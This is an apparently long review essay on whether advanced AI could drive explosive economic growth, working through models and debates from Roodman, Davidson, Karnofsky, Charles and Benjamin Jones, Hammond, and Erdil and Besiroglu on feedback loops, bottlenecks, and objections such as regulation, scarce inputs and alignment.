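A simple Bayesian calculation gives an idea of how far the slowdown should change someone's mind. Suppose that in 1960 a person gave each of the three views a one-in-three chance. The update depends on how likely each view made the next six decades:

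- If the hyperbola had continued, growth should have tripled. Allowing for bad luck, suppose there was a 5% chance that it would not rise at all.
- For growth modes, Ege Erdil's formula from the previous debate can be applied as of 1960, when output had doubled 23.4 times over the three phases of history. It gives a 79% chance that the industrial phase would last at least three more doublings.
- On the mechanism view, births had to fall worldwide and machines had to remain unable to replace researchers. Suppose the chances were 50% and 80%, which makes 40% for both.

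Multiplying each starting probability by these chances and dividing by the sum of the products gives the new probabilities. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for the stronger observation that growth fell by about half. Growth should keep its pace within a growth mode, so a fall that large is surprising there, and less surprising if growth depends partly on births.

| View | Starting probability | Chance that growth does not rise | New probability | Chance that growth halves | New probability |
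|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola continues | 33% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Growth modes | 33% | 79% | 64% | 20% | 39% |
| Mechanism | 33% | 40% | 32% | 30% | 59% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and small changes to them could reverse the ranking of growth modes and mechanism. The fall in the hyperbola's probability is more robust. Someone who initially gave the hyperbola an 80% chance and each alternative 10% would give the hyperbola only 25% after seeing that growth did not rise.

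We can infer much less about AI from the same evidence. Suppose two people both blame the slowdown on falling births. In 1960, one of them thought that machines would someday replace researchers, and gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2026. The other thought that machines never would. Six decades without machine-driven acceleration had an 80% chance on the first view and a 100% chance on the second, so an observer who had considered the two views equally plausible should now favour the second by only 56 to 44.

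However, if acceleration depends on a link that has been broken for sixty years, the historical curve cannot show when acceleration will return. AI forecasts based on this mechanism have to get the date from predictions about AI, which are harder to check than a curve.

### Whether growth has already peaked

Magnus Vinding, a writer on effective altruism, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same record. He argues that throughout earlier economic history, the growth rate clearly rose whenever the world economy doubled three times, but that it fell over the three doublings since about 1960. He takes this as weak inductive evidence that the long era of rising growth rates is over and that growth has already peaked.

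Physical limits make this more plausible to Vinding. Estimates suggest that computing could grow at its current rate for less than 250 years before reaching its ultimate limits, and a gradual slowdown should start well before then. He also points out that computers have far exceeded people at calculation and memory for decades and have taken on ever more of the world's mental work, yet economic growth has fallen. If human thinking were the main constraint on progress, he would expect growth to be rising by now. He thinks many other bottlenecks matter as much.

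His comparison of doublings is good evidence that something important changed. But the fall in births was also unprecedented. If it ended the acceleration, the pattern since 1960 is a guide to future growth only while research depends on the number of people.

Physical limits are also consistent with the growth rate peaking in the future. Suppose output can still grow a thousandfold. At a steady 3% a year, the economy would reach that limit in about 234 years, and at 30% a year in about 26. Growth must slow as output nears the limit, but it could be much faster before then.

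The argument about computers is harder to dismiss. Defenders of the mechanism can reply, as Alexander does, that computers have so far only assisted researchers. That is reasonable for calculators and databases, but it makes the theory hard to test, because supporters can dismiss any computer help that does not speed up growth as mere assistance. The reply will be less convincing if AI takes over most research and growth still does not rise.

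### Productivity that grows by addition

Callum Jones and colleagues challenge even the idea that steady growth is the normal state of a modern economy. They study total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which roughly corresponds to technology in the earlier models. Economists have assumed since the 1950s that TFP grows by a steady percentage. The alternative is that it grows by a steady amount:

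exponential: TFP next year = TFP × (1 + g) + noise

additive: TFP next year = TFP + b + noise

American TFP has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Its growth rate was therefore about 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60. On this account, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s occurred because the same increase is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

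To compare the models, Callum Jones and colleagues used each one to forecast American TFP ten years ahead at every date since 1890, then checked the forecasts against what happened. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, partly because productivity growth jumped in the 1930s. By 2022, when the data end, the probability of the additive model was close to 100%. The additive model's mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

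The additive model also made better forecasts for all but one of 23 countries. TFP rose in nearly a straight line even in South Korea and Taiwan during their "miracle" years. China was ambiguous, with a break around 1980 and some acceleration between 2000 and 2010. Judging by their predictions, professional forecasters of American productivity also seem to expect additive growth, although this contradicts economists' theories.

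If TFP keeps rising by 0.025 a year, growth will keep slowing. If capital also receives a third of income and grows in step with output, output per hour is proportional to TFP^1.5. Its growth would then fall from about 1.3% a year in 2026 to 0.8% in 2100, and workers in 2100 would produce only about twice as much per hour as they do now.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that technology naturally compounds. It is weaker evidence against another acceleration, because growth follows a straight line only within each historical period. Callum Jones and colleagues cite breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, with larger yearly increases after each. In the American data, with TFP set to 1 in 1890, the yearly increase rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Neither model could have forecast this rise. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks more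 like Hanson's growth modes than like a permanent decline, and the current line has already lasted almost as long as the previous one. The test also compares only two models, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it could not reject growth that curves upwards more weakly than an exponential.

Additive growth is compatible with hyperbolic growth if output can buy researchers. Suppose each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology, so that φ is zero. A constant number of researchers then produces a straight line. But if the number of researchers rises in proportion to output, and output is proportional to A^1.5, the equation becomes

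dA/dt = q·A^1.5

The growth rate of technology now rises with the square root of A, so the formula reaches infinity in finite time. The line would therefore be straight because the link between output and researchers broke, and AI could bend it upwards.

Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero, but research effort grew while TFP rose in a straight line, so each researcher must have been adding less, even in absolute terms. If research effort grew 4% a year while TFP grew 1.5%, constant increases imply a φ of about −2.7, which is near Roodman's estimate. The exponent in the equation then drops from 1.5 to −1.2, and growth slows even though higher output pays for more researchers. AI that did only research would then not restore accelerating growth, unless computing kept getting cheaper so that each dollar bought more research. Machines would also have to replace workers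 in the rest of the economy, so that output could grow faster than A^1.5.

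## Davidson's 2021 case that AI could bring explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) considered machines that replace people both in research and in the rest of the economy. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which had funded Roodman's forecast. Davidson asked what AI would have to do for growth to accelerate again, rather than extending a curve as Roodman had.

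The report was partly a check on a colleague's forecast. In a 2020 draft, Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth of about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. She gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Because she defined it by its effect on growth, strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100 would be equally strong reasons to think her probabilities were too high. Davidson looked for such reasons.

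Davidson set his threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, which doubles output every 2.6 years. His shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), illustrates the speed with electrification, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years and would have taken seven at ten times the pace. At 30% a year, output nearly triples in four years, so such an economy would complete the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

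### What machine workers change

Davidson compared many growth models. One of the most useful, which he adapted from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, has three equations. Leaving out constants and wear and tear, they are:

output: Y = A·K^α·L^γ

new capital: dK/dt = s·Y

new technology: dA/dt = A^φ·K^β·L^λ

A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labour, and s is the share of output that people reinvest. Research also uses capital and labour, with exponents β and λ. A fixed supply of land has the remaining exponent. Davidson used −2 for φ, which measures how much harder research gets. This is a rounded estimate from Bloom and Charles Jones's study of research productivity. Roodman's −3 comes from the same American data, but he treated output, not the number of researchers, as the input to research.

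Capital and technology are both accumulable here, so they reinforce each other. To see whether that is enough for growth to accelerate, hold the number of people constant and let capital grow at rate k and technology at rate a. Capital's growth rate rises only if output grows faster than capital:

a + α·k > k

Technology's growth rate rises only if the resources going into research grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty:

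β·k > (1 − φ)·a

Both can be true at once only if

β/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

Capital receives about 40% of income, so Davidson set α and β at 0.4, which makes the left side 0.67 and the right side 3. The first condition requires technology to grow at more than 60% of capital's rate, and the second requires it to grow at less than 13% of that rate.

Growth therefore depends on the supply of people. Suppose labour has an exponent of 0.5 in both production and research, which leaves 0.1 for land, and the numbers of workers and researchers both grow 2.1% a year. Technology then grows 0.75% a year, while capital and output grow 3%:

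0.75 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 3

The economy returns to this steady growth after a disturbance. If the population grew only 1% a year, output growth would settle at 1.4%. If the population stopped growing, output growth would gradually fall towards zero.

Suppose machines can do everything that people do, in research as well as production. They take over labour's exponent, so α and β rise to 0.9. The left side of the condition becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9, well above 3, and growth accelerates. Technology grows a quarter as fast as capital in this example, so it adds 0.25 to capital's 0.9, for a total of 1.15. That is the same total as in Roodman's illustrative economy when extra output still meant extra people, so machine workers reverse the effect of the demographic transition.

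The acceleration can still be very slow. If machine workers at first cost as much as human ones, so investment doesn't jump when they arrive, output growth in the example starts at about 3.5%. It takes a century to reach 6% and almost two centuries to reach 30%. If machine workers were cheap enough to raise growth to 10% immediately, it would reach 30% about 50 years later. The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but the timing depends heavily on how much the machines cost. In Hanson's model, most of the speed came from computers halving in price every two years, which is much faster than an improvement of 0.75% a year.

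Davidson estimated from the models that growth might take a few decades to reach 30% after AI replaced workers, since people would first have to build enough machines. He personally expected it to take only years.

### Automating production, research or both

The two kinds of automation have different effects. In the same example, replacing people in only one of the two activities changes either α or β:

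| Where machines replace people | β/(1 − α), which must exceed 3 | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.67 | steady at 3% |
| Research only | 1.5 | settles at 3.5% |
| Production only | 4 | accelerates, reaching 30% after more than three centuries |
| Both | 9 | accelerates, reaching 30% after almost two centuries |

Automating research alone does little to raise long-run growth, because the supply of human workers still limits production and each further improvement in technology is harder to find. Growth could rise for a while, though, as machines took over research. Automating production has a larger effect because extra output can then buy more of nearly every input to production.

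Davidson also tried a stricter version, in which more machines can't make up for a shortage of people in the work humans still do. Automating production then causes lasting acceleration only if land and other fixed inputs don't matter, and automating research does so only if φ is above zero. In his reading, economic models predict explosive growth under full automation for realistic parameter values, but under partial automation for only some of those values.

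Davidson still expected fully automated research to bring explosive growth, mainly because automated researchers could work out how to automate everything else. The value of φ also differs widely between fields. He cited estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, where research has become harder much more slowly than in the economy as a whole. If those fields determine how cheaply people can make more AI workers, the number of AI workers could grow at an accelerating rate even while other research got much harder. The first argument assumes that every essential job can be automated, which the equations can't establish.

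Davidson thought AI could drive explosive growth if it were a "virtual worker", able to do any task that a top human worker could do remotely. He thought such systems would soon develop the robots needed for physical work. Less capable AI might be enough if it quickly automated a very wide range of tasks.

### Adjusting Roodman's forecast

Roodman's fitted curve gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% chance of it falling between 2034 and 2065. Davidson did not accept this as a forecast because he thought extra output had stopped producing extra workers in rich countries around 1880. He would trust the curve again only if AI could replace workers.

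Davidson tested how much the curve's unrealistically high starting growth rate matters by building a simpler model that starts from the actual rate. He divided history into periods in which output rose by a factor of 1.6 and calculated how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. The model projects future growth by picking one of these changes at random, applying it to the current growth rate, and repeating this for each later period. Recent changes are more likely to be picked, with a change from 3000 BC given 23% of the weight of one from 2000.

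The model moves Roodman's median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2093, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2036 and about a 15% chance that it never comes. Starting the data in 1800 delays the median to 2302, so the forecast for this century depends on estimates of growth before the industrial era, which are the weakest. The model also treats every past change in the sample as a possible future change, whether or not its cause still exists. It is a reasonable correction to Roodman's dates, but it can't show whether the old feedback will return.

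Davidson used these projections to argue that the historical record does not rule out explosive growth. If AI replaced workers, he would expect growth between Roodman's projection and his own; otherwise, he would go back to ordinary economic forecasts.

### Steady growth, slower growth or an explosion

The main evidence for steady growth is the long, even rise in output per person in the leading economies. Economists surveyed for a 2018 study expected world output per person to grow 2.1% a year until 2100, on average, and none put the chance of average growth above 6% as high as one in ten. But the survey included growth rates only from the twentieth century, and none of its questions covered extreme outcomes or advanced AI. The economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

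Formal forecasts implied an even lower probability of explosive growth. Some put average growth at about 2% with a standard deviation of 1%, which makes 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations above that average. These models assume that growth fluctuates around a constant long-run average, and their tiny probabilities mostly follow from that assumption.

Davidson looked for a theory to explain why growth would stay steady and found few good candidates. One model, by the economist Pietro Peretto, needs no precisely tuned parameter because new firms absorb the extra gains from research. It also implies that if a government banned new firms, output would reach infinity in finite time. Davidson preferred Charles Jones's semi-endogenous theory, which ties growth to the number of researchers, and gave it about a 75% chance of explaining the recent past.

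This theory supports both of the less familiar outcomes, a slowdown and explosive growth. Davidson thought explosive growth was more likely than not if AI could replace workers, and that otherwise a slowdown was more likely than steady growth.

Davidson had a separate argument for people who distrust all such theories. By Roodman's figures, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Someone in 1750 who refused to believe in growth far outside the observed range would have been wrong about the next two centuries. Davidson argued that to rule out explosive growth, one must reject every theory that makes it plausible, which is hard to do while admitting ignorance about what drives growth. Both those who give it almost no chance and those who confidently predict it thus bear the burden of proof.

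This is a good reason to reject a probability near zero, but it doesn't settle what the probability should be. The growth rate rose tenfold twice in the 7,000 years after 5000 BC, while output doubled about 15 times. If such a rise is equally likely in every year, the chance of another between 2021 and 2100 is about 2%. The chance is about 36% if a rise is equally likely during each doubling of output and output keeps growing 3% a year. Because we don't know what causes growth, we don't know which assumption to use.

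### How Davidson reached 30%

Davidson's final probabilities concern world output per person:

| Growth before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Roughly steady, at 1.5–5% | about 25% |
| Slower, below 1.5% | about 40% |

They add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. The first comes mostly from multiplying three judgements:

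- a 45% chance that people develop a virtual worker by 2080, early enough for growth to build up before 2100;
- an 80% chance that such AI would cause explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way;
- a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck stops it.

This gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total close to 30%. Davidson said that on another day he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60%, and he gives 25% in his summary. He was more confident that the probability is at least 10%, because he put the chance that the AI arrives in time at more than 30% and the chance that explosive growth then follows at more than a third.

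These numbers are not independent support for Cotra's forecast. The 45% is a weighted average of three sources, and about four-fifths of it comes from Cotra's framework with Davidson's more cautious settings. Her 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 is more than twice the 38% chance Davidson gives to any sustained growth above 5%. He showed that economic arguments aren't enough to dismiss her forecast, but his own figures don't match it under her definition of "transformative".

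The 45% is also the figure most likely to have changed since 2021. Someone who now considers a virtual worker almost certain by 2080, but accepts Davidson's other judgements, would put the probability of explosive growth at about 60%. Most of their remaining doubt would be about economics.

Davidson's list of further research suggests what could change his mind. He had spent very little time on bottlenecks, so good evidence about them could greatly raise or lower his estimate. He wanted to know why economists gave explosive growth such low probabilities, and whether growth had accelerated before the industrial revolution, which Garfinkel doubted. A convincing theory in which growth stays steady despite slower population growth would strengthen the case for the status quo.

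He also thought an explosion should show early signs in economic data. In the model above, partial automation is enough to accelerate growth once capital's exponent passes 0.75 in both production and research. Capital's share of income was about 40% and had risen only about 5% in 20 years, which made Davidson doubt an explosion would come within two decades. At that pace, the share would take well over a century to reach 75%, so an explosion before 2100 would require automation to speed up greatly.

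### Copied workers and the limits of growth

Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, used its central idea in his "most important century" essays. *The Duplicator* (Karnofsky 2021) replaces AI with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies people. Each copy has the original's skills and can start work at once. Karnofsky argued that such a machine could make the economy double every year or even every month, and that advanced AI or "digital people", computer simulations of human minds, could have the same effect.

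A footnote gives an example in which, at first, 100 people produce 100 units of output, making one more copy of a person takes 10 units, and the ideas of 100 people raise productivity by 5% a year. If doubling the number of people always doubles the rate of productivity growth, output grows 15.5% in the first year and 33% in the ninth. The fifteenth year is the first in which output doubles.

The result depends on how hard ideas are to find. Like Kremer's simplest model, the example assumes that each idea adds a fixed percentage to productivity. With Davidson's φ of −2 instead, growth in the ninth year is only 19%, and output does not double within a year until about the 34th. Growth still accelerates because the example leaves out land, materials and energy, so only output limits the number of copies.

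Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* answered people who find explosive growth too strange to take seriously by arguing that growth at today's familiar pace can't last either. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without greatly exceeding the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concluded that people should be ready for stagnation, explosion or collapse as well as for continued steady growth.

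Some readers objected that life could keep improving without more material, and Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021). The objection has some force because GWP measures the value of what people buy, and a better song need not contain more atoms than a worse one. The calculation rules out endless growth only if the value people can get from each atom is also limited. But denying that limit means expecting one atom to be worth more than the whole present economy, which Karnofsky thought would require changes in human life far beyond any in history.

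Others accepted the calculation but told Karnofsky it would not matter for a few thousand years. He answered in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to imagine an observer billions of years old, to whom the present rate of growth has only just begun. To such an observer, a few generations of steady growth look like a brief exception rather than the natural state of an economy.

That is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as the safe default over very long periods, but it gives little guidance about this century. If today's growth were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance that it would end by 2100 would be about 1%, and it might end in stagnation rather than explosive growth. Explosive growth would also reach Karnofsky's limit much sooner, in about 620 years at 30% a year.

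## Bottlenecks and other economic objections to explosive growth

A bottleneck is a task or input that is hard to expand or replace, so it limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Davidson estimated a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, although he had spent very little time on bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's report, thought bottlenecks were "where the action is" and 30% growth was very unlikely.

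### Tasks that need one another

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how industries that improve slowly come to hold back an economy's growth. When one industry becomes far more productive than the rest, its prices fall and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so the slower industries make up more and more of the economy. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Farming once produced about half of American output, but food became so cheap that farming now accounts for only a couple of per cent.

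In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. In their model, total output Y combines many tasks:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily people replace one task with another when prices change. If σ is one-half and the relative price of a task halves, people use only 41% more of it compared with other tasks, so its share of spending falls. Whenever σ is below one, ρ is negative and the tasks are complements. A negative power gives the fastest-growing part less and less weight. Hanson had joined his growth modes with a similar formula, but his power was positive, so the fastest-growing part gained weight instead.

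Suppose σ is one-half, so ρ is −1, and the output of each task, Yᵢ, starts at 1. Machines then do half of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Those tasks add nothing to the average of Yᵢ^(−1), so the average drops from 1 to one-half and total output only doubles, from 1 to 2. Output would quadruple if the workers and equipment no longer needed for the automated tasks all moved to the others.

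*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the general rule that if a fraction f of tasks remains unautomated, output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ), or f^((1−ρ)/ρ) if the freed resources move to those tasks. The table applies both formulas, with results from the second in brackets.

| Tasks not automated | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times (2.8) | 2 times (4) | 4 times (8) |
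| 25% | 2 times (8) | 4 times (16) | 16 times (64) |
| 10% | 3.2 times (32) | 10 times (100) | 100 times (1,000) |
| 5% | 4.5 times (89) | 20 times (400) | 400 times (8,000) |

Davidson and Benjamin Jones disagreed about how much income would rise if half of all tasks became infinitely productive. Jones calculated a rise of only 50%, while Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds, calculated that income would quadruple. Jones's figure implies that the elasticity is about 0.37 and that displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If they all found other work, output would at least double at any elasticity.

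Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply output about 14-fold. If resources freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, this requires machines to take over about 58% of tasks when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is two-thirds, 73% when it is one-half and 83% when it is one-third. These are minimums because they assume that machines produce unlimited amounts, which real machines will not do. Partial automation could therefore produce a decade of explosive growth, but it would have to happen quickly and cover most of the economy.

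In the same model, centuries of automation could leave growth steady. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) works through a version in which output grows 2% a year if σ is one-half, capital is plentiful and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines instead take over 1% of the original tasks each year, growth is 4% when half of the tasks remain, 20% when a tenth remain and 40% when a twentieth remain. The tasks not yet automated are bottlenecks that slow growth, and automating the last few makes growth very fast.

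### Weak links in the American economy

Economists often call such tasks weak links. The term comes partly from Kremer's O-ring theory, also from 1993, in which one failure in production can ruin everything. The theory is named after the seal that failed when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) measured how much American growth has come from automation. Replacing a worker with a machine that costs the same saves a firm nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Jones and Tonetti asked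 ChatGPT which tasks each industry had automated, a method they call "heroic".

They then simulated the future, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Both simulations contain weak links, and their results differ mostly because machines take over tasks at different speeds. People who expect explosive growth and their critics disagree about that speed.

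Jones and Tonetti's paper is still preliminary, and its figures have changed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report results that put output 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year at first and 0.7 later. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version in which an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow and growth to reach at least 30% by then.

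In a separate essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. His best evidence is the history of computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his estimate that the computer on a desk today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% throughout that period. One side of the debate in Asterisk makes the same point about electricity and the chemical industry.

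Erdil and Besiroglu reply that labour is the one major input that people can't increase by reinvesting output, and that none of these technologies changed this. A machine that replaced workers in general would change it. But their reply depends on machines eventually doing nearly everything, and the weak-links argument is about how long that would take.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) offer a reason why even the last tasks might be automated. In their model, doing a task produces data that can train machines to do it. When tasks are strong complements, the economy needs more of the unautomated ones, so it also produces more data about them. Automation is slow at the end, but output still becomes infinite in finite time if people also keep investing in capital. The result assumes that data never loses its value and that enough of it can automate any task.

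### Disruption, politics and demand

Benjamin Jones also rejected Davidson's argument that growth has risen tenfold before, because the ratio depends on how close to zero early growth was. The record clearly shows only that growth has risen by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 who had seen growth rise by 0.3 points could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. This is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, which is all Davidson claimed for it.

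At 30% growth a year, people would become about 700 times richer in 25 years, a figure Jones rounded up to 1,000. He doubted that a society could replace its equipment, infrastructure and skills that quickly. Even if AI drove every car, adding more cars would not make journeys faster, and someone would still have to invent and build a new means of transport. Pilots, doctors, aircraft owners and others whose jobs or investments were about to become worthless would try to stop the change.

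Davidson thought some of the growth would need little new infrastructure. World output was about $10,000 per person, and some people already spent $1 million a year. If AI gave everyone what those people buy, output would rise 100-fold, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth. He also argued that a region that welcomed AI would outgrow the others until they copied it or it dominated the world economy. Jones doubted that AI would end the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that stop poor countries from using existing technology. But he found 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

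Another reviewer argued that output might not rise at all even if productivity did, because people could take most of the gain as free time. If wages rose 10% a year, a worker who started at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35 and might choose to retire. Davidson replied that if machines also did the work, people could stop working without reducing production. The reviewer agreed in principle, but asked how many robot servants one family could use.

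This reviewer also objected that spending moves towards whatever improves most slowly. When refrigerators become cheap, people spend more on holidays and surgery rather than on more refrigerators. The very rich buy hand-made suits because the suits take so much labour to make. This objection weakens Davidson's 100-fold example, since much of what a millionaire buys is land and other people's time, which the whole world can't have in the same quantity.

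The reviewer thought that even if AI could replace people in every task, the probability of explosive growth was about 20% for productivity and close to zero for output. The estimate for output seems too low. The reviewer accepted that billions of poor people could consume far more before demand became a serious limit, and that people may always want better health. Davidson added that countries competing for military power might always want more weapons. If AI research could keep extending life, demand for AI and robots could keep growing long after everyone had enough household goods.

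### Signs in the economic data

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that information technology was already pushing the economy towards a singularity. If machines were becoming good substitutes for workers, the growth rate and the share of income going to capital should rise, and computers should make up a rapidly growing share of the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek report that he found no such evidence. Capital's share had risen a little, but other causes could easily explain the rise.

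In a September 2025 revision of their review, they add that updating the tests to 2025 leaves his conclusions unchanged. The supply chains for robots and computers also showed little sign of an explosion. These results are evidence that an economic explosion had not already begun by then. They are weaker evidence against one that begins with automated research, which would show few signs in economic data beforehand.

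Daron Acemoglu made a much smaller forecast in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55% and output by at most 0.90% in total over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that he left out changes to the process of science because he thought such large advances unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore applies to AI that helps with existing jobs, not to AI that does research, which is the case Davidson's argument depends on.

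Even within those limits, the figure is sensitive to assumptions about jobs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1.

### Knife edges on both sides

Samuel Hammond objected to the models themselves in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In the simplest of them, AI workers count as capital, K, and output is

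Y = A·K^α

With technology A fixed, growth fades if α is even slightly below 1, stays steady if α is exactly 1, and explodes if α is above 1. Economists call this a knife edge because a tiny change in α completely changes the result. Hammond called forecasts of explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of this knife edge.

His criticism is fair for this equation, but Erdil and Besiroglu also let technology improve. Let d be the sum of the exponents of all physical inputs that people can accumulate, and let r be the long-run percentage increase in technology when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

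d + r > 1

This is Davidson's condition for acceleration in another form. Bloom and Charles Jones's study of research productivity implies that r is about 0.32, so d only has to exceed 0.68. If machines could replace all workers and land's share of income were 5%, d would be 0.95, above the threshold.

In this model, growth is steady only when d and r add up to exactly 1. Roodman had found that steady growth also required an exact value in his illustrative economy. Charles Jones's theory avoids this requirement, but only while the number of researchers keeps growing. Anyone who rejects explosive growth because it depends on a special assumption should therefore be equally suspicious of permanent 2% growth.

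Hammond's stronger point is that nobody knows whether r would stay at 0.32. That estimate comes from the record of human researchers, and he expected r to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers soared. He also doubted that growth in one industry adds up to growth in the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits to make more pizza, but eventually people want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help make those. If r did fall to zero, growth could accelerate only if d were above 1, and doubling every physical input gives no reason to expect that.

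Hammond still expected AI to raise growth temporarily, and possibly dramatically, but not to sustain growth of 30%. He thought today's institutions would not survive even a fraction of that pace. Erdil and Besiroglu had cited China, which has sustained 10% growth and briefly reached 15%, but China was catching up from a much lower level. Hammond compared the difference to a car whose passengers can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600.

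### Regulation, scarce inputs and alignment

Erdil and Besiroglu's review, for the research group Epoch AI, gives three arguments for explosive growth. One is the feedback between output and technology, and another is the large one-off gain from automating most tasks. The third requires no new technology after AI can replace workers. If one AI worker costs c dollars and people save a share s of output, growth can exceed 30% when

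c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimated c at $15,000 by assuming that AI needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. Saving 20% of output would then be enough, and many countries save that much. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, c is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Scientists know the brain's computing speed only roughly, so the estimate of c is uncertain, but c falls as hardware gets cheaper. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, hardware prices fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

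Against these arguments they set nine objections, and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Scarce inputs such as land and energy | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| Difficulty of aligning AI | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
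| Preference for human-made goods and services | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

On regulation, they expected something closer to nuclear arms control than to the rules on nuclear power, because AI would bring enormous wealth and military strength to any country that defected. Britain tried from the 1780s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans. That is some evidence that countries can't keep a valuable technology to themselves, but little evidence about whether most of them might agree to slow one down.

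Scarce inputs will eventually limit growth, so the question is when. Sunlight supplies roughly a thousand times the energy people use, and buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that output could grow about 100-fold even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does now, which is enough for over 17 years of growth at 30% a year. But their estimate is based on how much land and energy exists and doesn't account for how quickly people could build the power stations, mines and factories to use it.

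Alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could create a bottleneck even if AI were capable of every task. If companies kept people in charge of important decisions because they didn't trust AI, those decisions would count as unautomated tasks. If people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one-third, output could rise at most eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this bottleneck could well block explosive growth, but considered both numbers pessimistic.

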